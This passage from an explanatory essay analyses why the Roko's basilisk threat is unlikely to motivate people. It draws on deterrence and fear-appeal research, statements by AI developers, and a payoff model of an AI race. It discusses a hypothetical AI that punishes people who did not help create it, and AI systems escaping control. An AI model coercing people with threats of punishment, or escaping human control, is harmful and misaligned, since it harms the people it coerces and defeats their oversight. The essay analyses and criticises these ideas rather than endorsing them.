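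Lee and McCrary's study of Florida supports this. They compared arrests just before and just after people's eighteenth birthdays, when the courts start to punish new crimes much more harshly. If severity mattered a great deal, arrests should drop sharply at that age, but they found hardly any drop. Young offenders may be unusually bad at thinking ahead, so the result may not apply to everyone. A severe punishment can have some effect. In California, where a third serious conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years to life, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) estimated that the law reduced arrests among people with two such convictions by 17 to 20 per cent. But those people had already been through the courts twice and knew that the state could find them and lock them up.

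Swift and certain punishment once seemed to be a strong deterrent. In a programme in Hawaii called HOPE, judges sent people to jail for a few days as soon as they broke the rules of their probation. In a randomised trial, participants were 55 per cent less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime within a year. A later trial with about 1,500 people in four other states found no such benefit overall. So even a real, visible and immediate punishment doesn't always change what people do.

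Nobody has ever seen the punisher catch or punish anyone, so people can't learn the chance of punishment, *q*, from experience, as a burglar can learn how likely the local police are to catch him. Research on crime also suggests that a more severe punishment, a larger *L*, would make up for a small *q* less than expected value implies.

Delay weakens the threat further. Psychologists and economists have found that people usually care less about something the further off it is, which they call discounting. Suppose someone discounts future losses by 5 per cent a year and expects the AI to arrive in 30 years. A loss of *L* would then count today as

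*L*/1.05³⁰, or about 0.23*L*.

In the two-move game, this raises the chance of punishment needed to make contributing worthwhile from 20 per cent to 86 per cent. In the worked example with a punishment of a billion, contributing now avoids an expected loss of about 2,300 instead of 10,000. That is less than the 5,000 she would give up, so she should refuse.

Discounting weakens the threat only to a limited extent. Someone who expects the AI in three years would discount the loss by only about 14 per cent, and no ordinary discount rate can cancel a loss that she can imagine to be as large as she likes. People do discount future losses, but many philosophers think it is irrational to care less about one's own pain simply because it is in the future.

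Some people prefer to get pain over with. Berns and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, gave electric shocks to the feet of 32 volunteers and let them choose between shocks of different strengths after different waits. About a quarter of them sometimes chose a stronger shock to avoid waiting for a weaker one. A person who dreads the AI's punishment in this way might give up a lot to stop waiting. But contributing wouldn't end the wait, because she would still wonder whether she had given enough, or whether the AI would ever know.

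### What frightening messages can do

Public health campaigns have tested fear more directly, with pictures of diseased lungs and films of car crashes. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples containing 27,372 people. On average, the frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation, so the median person who received a message would rank above about 61 per cent of those who didn't. The messages worked better when they also told people they could protect themselves, and when they asked for a one-time action.

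Researchers disagree about how much the reassurance matters. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages helped a little even without it. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied both fear and people's confidence that they could do something about the threat, and that measured behaviour. They found that fear changed behaviour only when that confidence was high. Very few experiments met these conditions, so their conclusion rests on less data, but it comes from the studies closest to the question here.

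A smoker who fears cancer knows to stop smoking, but someone who fears the punisher doesn't know which project might produce it, how much help it would require, or whether a contributor would really be safe. When people in these studies have no clear way to protect themselves, they tend to deal with the fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is exaggerated. The survey of LessWrong users, most of whom stopped worrying within an hour, fits this pattern.

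The health campaigns also differ from the basilisk because they warn people of a danger rather than threaten them. Nobody plans to harm a smoker's lungs as punishment for smoking, so the warning gives her no one to resent. People often get angry when they learn that somebody is trying to coerce them, and the commenter who predicted a mob with pitchforks expected this reaction.

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, suggest why an idea can hold people's attention without deserving it. They apply the sociologist Max Weber's notion of charisma to events. Their main example is Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, whose vividness they think makes it harder to judge real risks. People can worry about only so much, so a dramatic danger can leave too little concern for a dull one, such as climate change. The basilisk,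 with its monstrous name and its victim who is doomed by hearing about it, is charismatic in this sense. That may explain why so many people have told the story even though few have acted on it.

### What people who build AI say drives them

The punisher might still get built if enough people in the AI industry feared it. Many of them say they are afraid of AI, but the danger they describe would kill both those who helped build it and those who refused.

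In September 2026, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote on Twitter that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. One put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. The other, Jacob Coxon, took this fear as a reason to stop building AI and resigned, according to NDTV before his equity had vested. Later that month Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems were beginning to speed up their own development across the industry. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, but the other two depend on rivals.

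People who are worried about AI seem to draw a similar conclusion. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 per cent said it was advancing too slowly. If fear of a future AI generally made people want to speed it up, many more should have said it was advancing too slowly.

AI developers usually cite rivals as their reason for continuing. In May 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic makes a similar case in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety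 leading the field than to leave that place to others.

People also build AI because they find it exciting. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told The New Yorker in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". At the launch of his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk said he thought AI would probably turn out well, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it didn't.

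None of these statements proves a motive. A company that wants investment or looser regulation has good reason to talk about dangerous rivals, and people don't always know why they do what they do. Few executives would admit to fearing punishment by a future AI. But these people also stand to gain money, influence and fame, which are enough to explain their behaviour without the basilisk.

### How a race differs from the punisher's threat

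A race between AI companies can trap people in a situation like the basilisk. They may all wish that nobody would build a dangerous AI, yet each may build one because of what the others might do. Their reasons differ from those in the basilisk, though, as a small model shows.

Suppose two companies each decide whether to build a very powerful AI or pause. If the first AI built stays under control, its owner gains 10 and the other company loses 10. If it escapes control, both lose 90. If both companies build, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows one company's average result at a 5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of losing control.

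| Chance of losing control | Company's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build | 5 | −4.5 |
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −14 |
| 20% | Build | −10 | −18 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −26 |

At 5 per cent, building is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies build and get −4.5, although both would get 0 if they paused. At 20 per cent, a company should pause if it trusts its rival to pause and build only if it expects its rival to build, which makes the race a coordination game. With these payoffs the change comes at 10 per cent, so a company that became more afraid of AI would have more reason to accept an agreement.

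Fear works in the opposite direction in the punisher's game, where the more people fear what the AI would do to refusers, the more reason they have to help build it. In the race, losing control harms everybody, so fear of the AI never favours building. A company has a reason to build because it loses 10 if its rival wins, and that loss comes from the rival.

The problems an agreement would have to solve also depend on how high companies or governments think the risk of losing control is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that any arms control agreement on AI would be extremely unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out and race ahead. That is a serious worry if they think the risk is low, as in the first half of the table. If they think it is high, the main difficulty is checking that the other side has paused.

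Anthropic's bet is another reason to race, and it doesn't depend on wanting to win. Suppose a careful company thinks its own AI would escape control 10 per cent of the time and its rival's 30 per cent. If it pauses, the risk is 30 per cent. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 20 per cent. But the race may make both companies hurry. If hurrying raises their risks to 20 and 45 per cent, the overall risk becomes 32.5 per cent, and the careful company has made things worse by joining. People can disagree about which case is more realistic without fearing punishment.

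### Critics who see the basilisk in the industry

Some critics think basilisk-like reasoning is at work in the industry. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko’s basilisk* (2025) tries to explain why the investor Peter Thiel warns of a coming doomsday while, in the blogger's view, backing both sides. The blogger suggests the basilisk because it is "the only thing that comes to mind". This is a guess by elimination, and an investor's hedging doesn't need such an unusual explanation.

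Musk is also often named as someone the threat may have moved, because he and Grimes began their romance over a pun on Roko's basilisk. She had called a character in a 2015 music video "Rococo Basilisk", and he thought of the same pun three years later. Musk had therefore heard of the idea, but by then he had already been funding AI research for several years and had given his reasons, including his distrust of Google.

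Writing in Defector about the two Anthropic researchers, Albert Burneko notes that, apart from Coxon, people who predict that AI may exterminate humanity mostly keep working at the companies that make it. He suspects them of marketing and self-importance, but allows that they may believe what they say. In that case, he argues, they have given up on the possibility that people could decide together not to build such an AI. In his view, this is basically how the basilisk works. People imagine a fixed future and then obey it, which "makes the future into the past".

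Burneko describes a real habit of thought. Altman's email and Anthropic's bet both start from the assumption that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and if enough capable people assume this, they help to make it true. But the assumption could be correct, and someone who makes it may be trying to limit the damage. People can also act on it without fearing punishment by a future AI. An engineer who thinks AI is inevitable might join a company to earn a good salary or to make the product a little safer.
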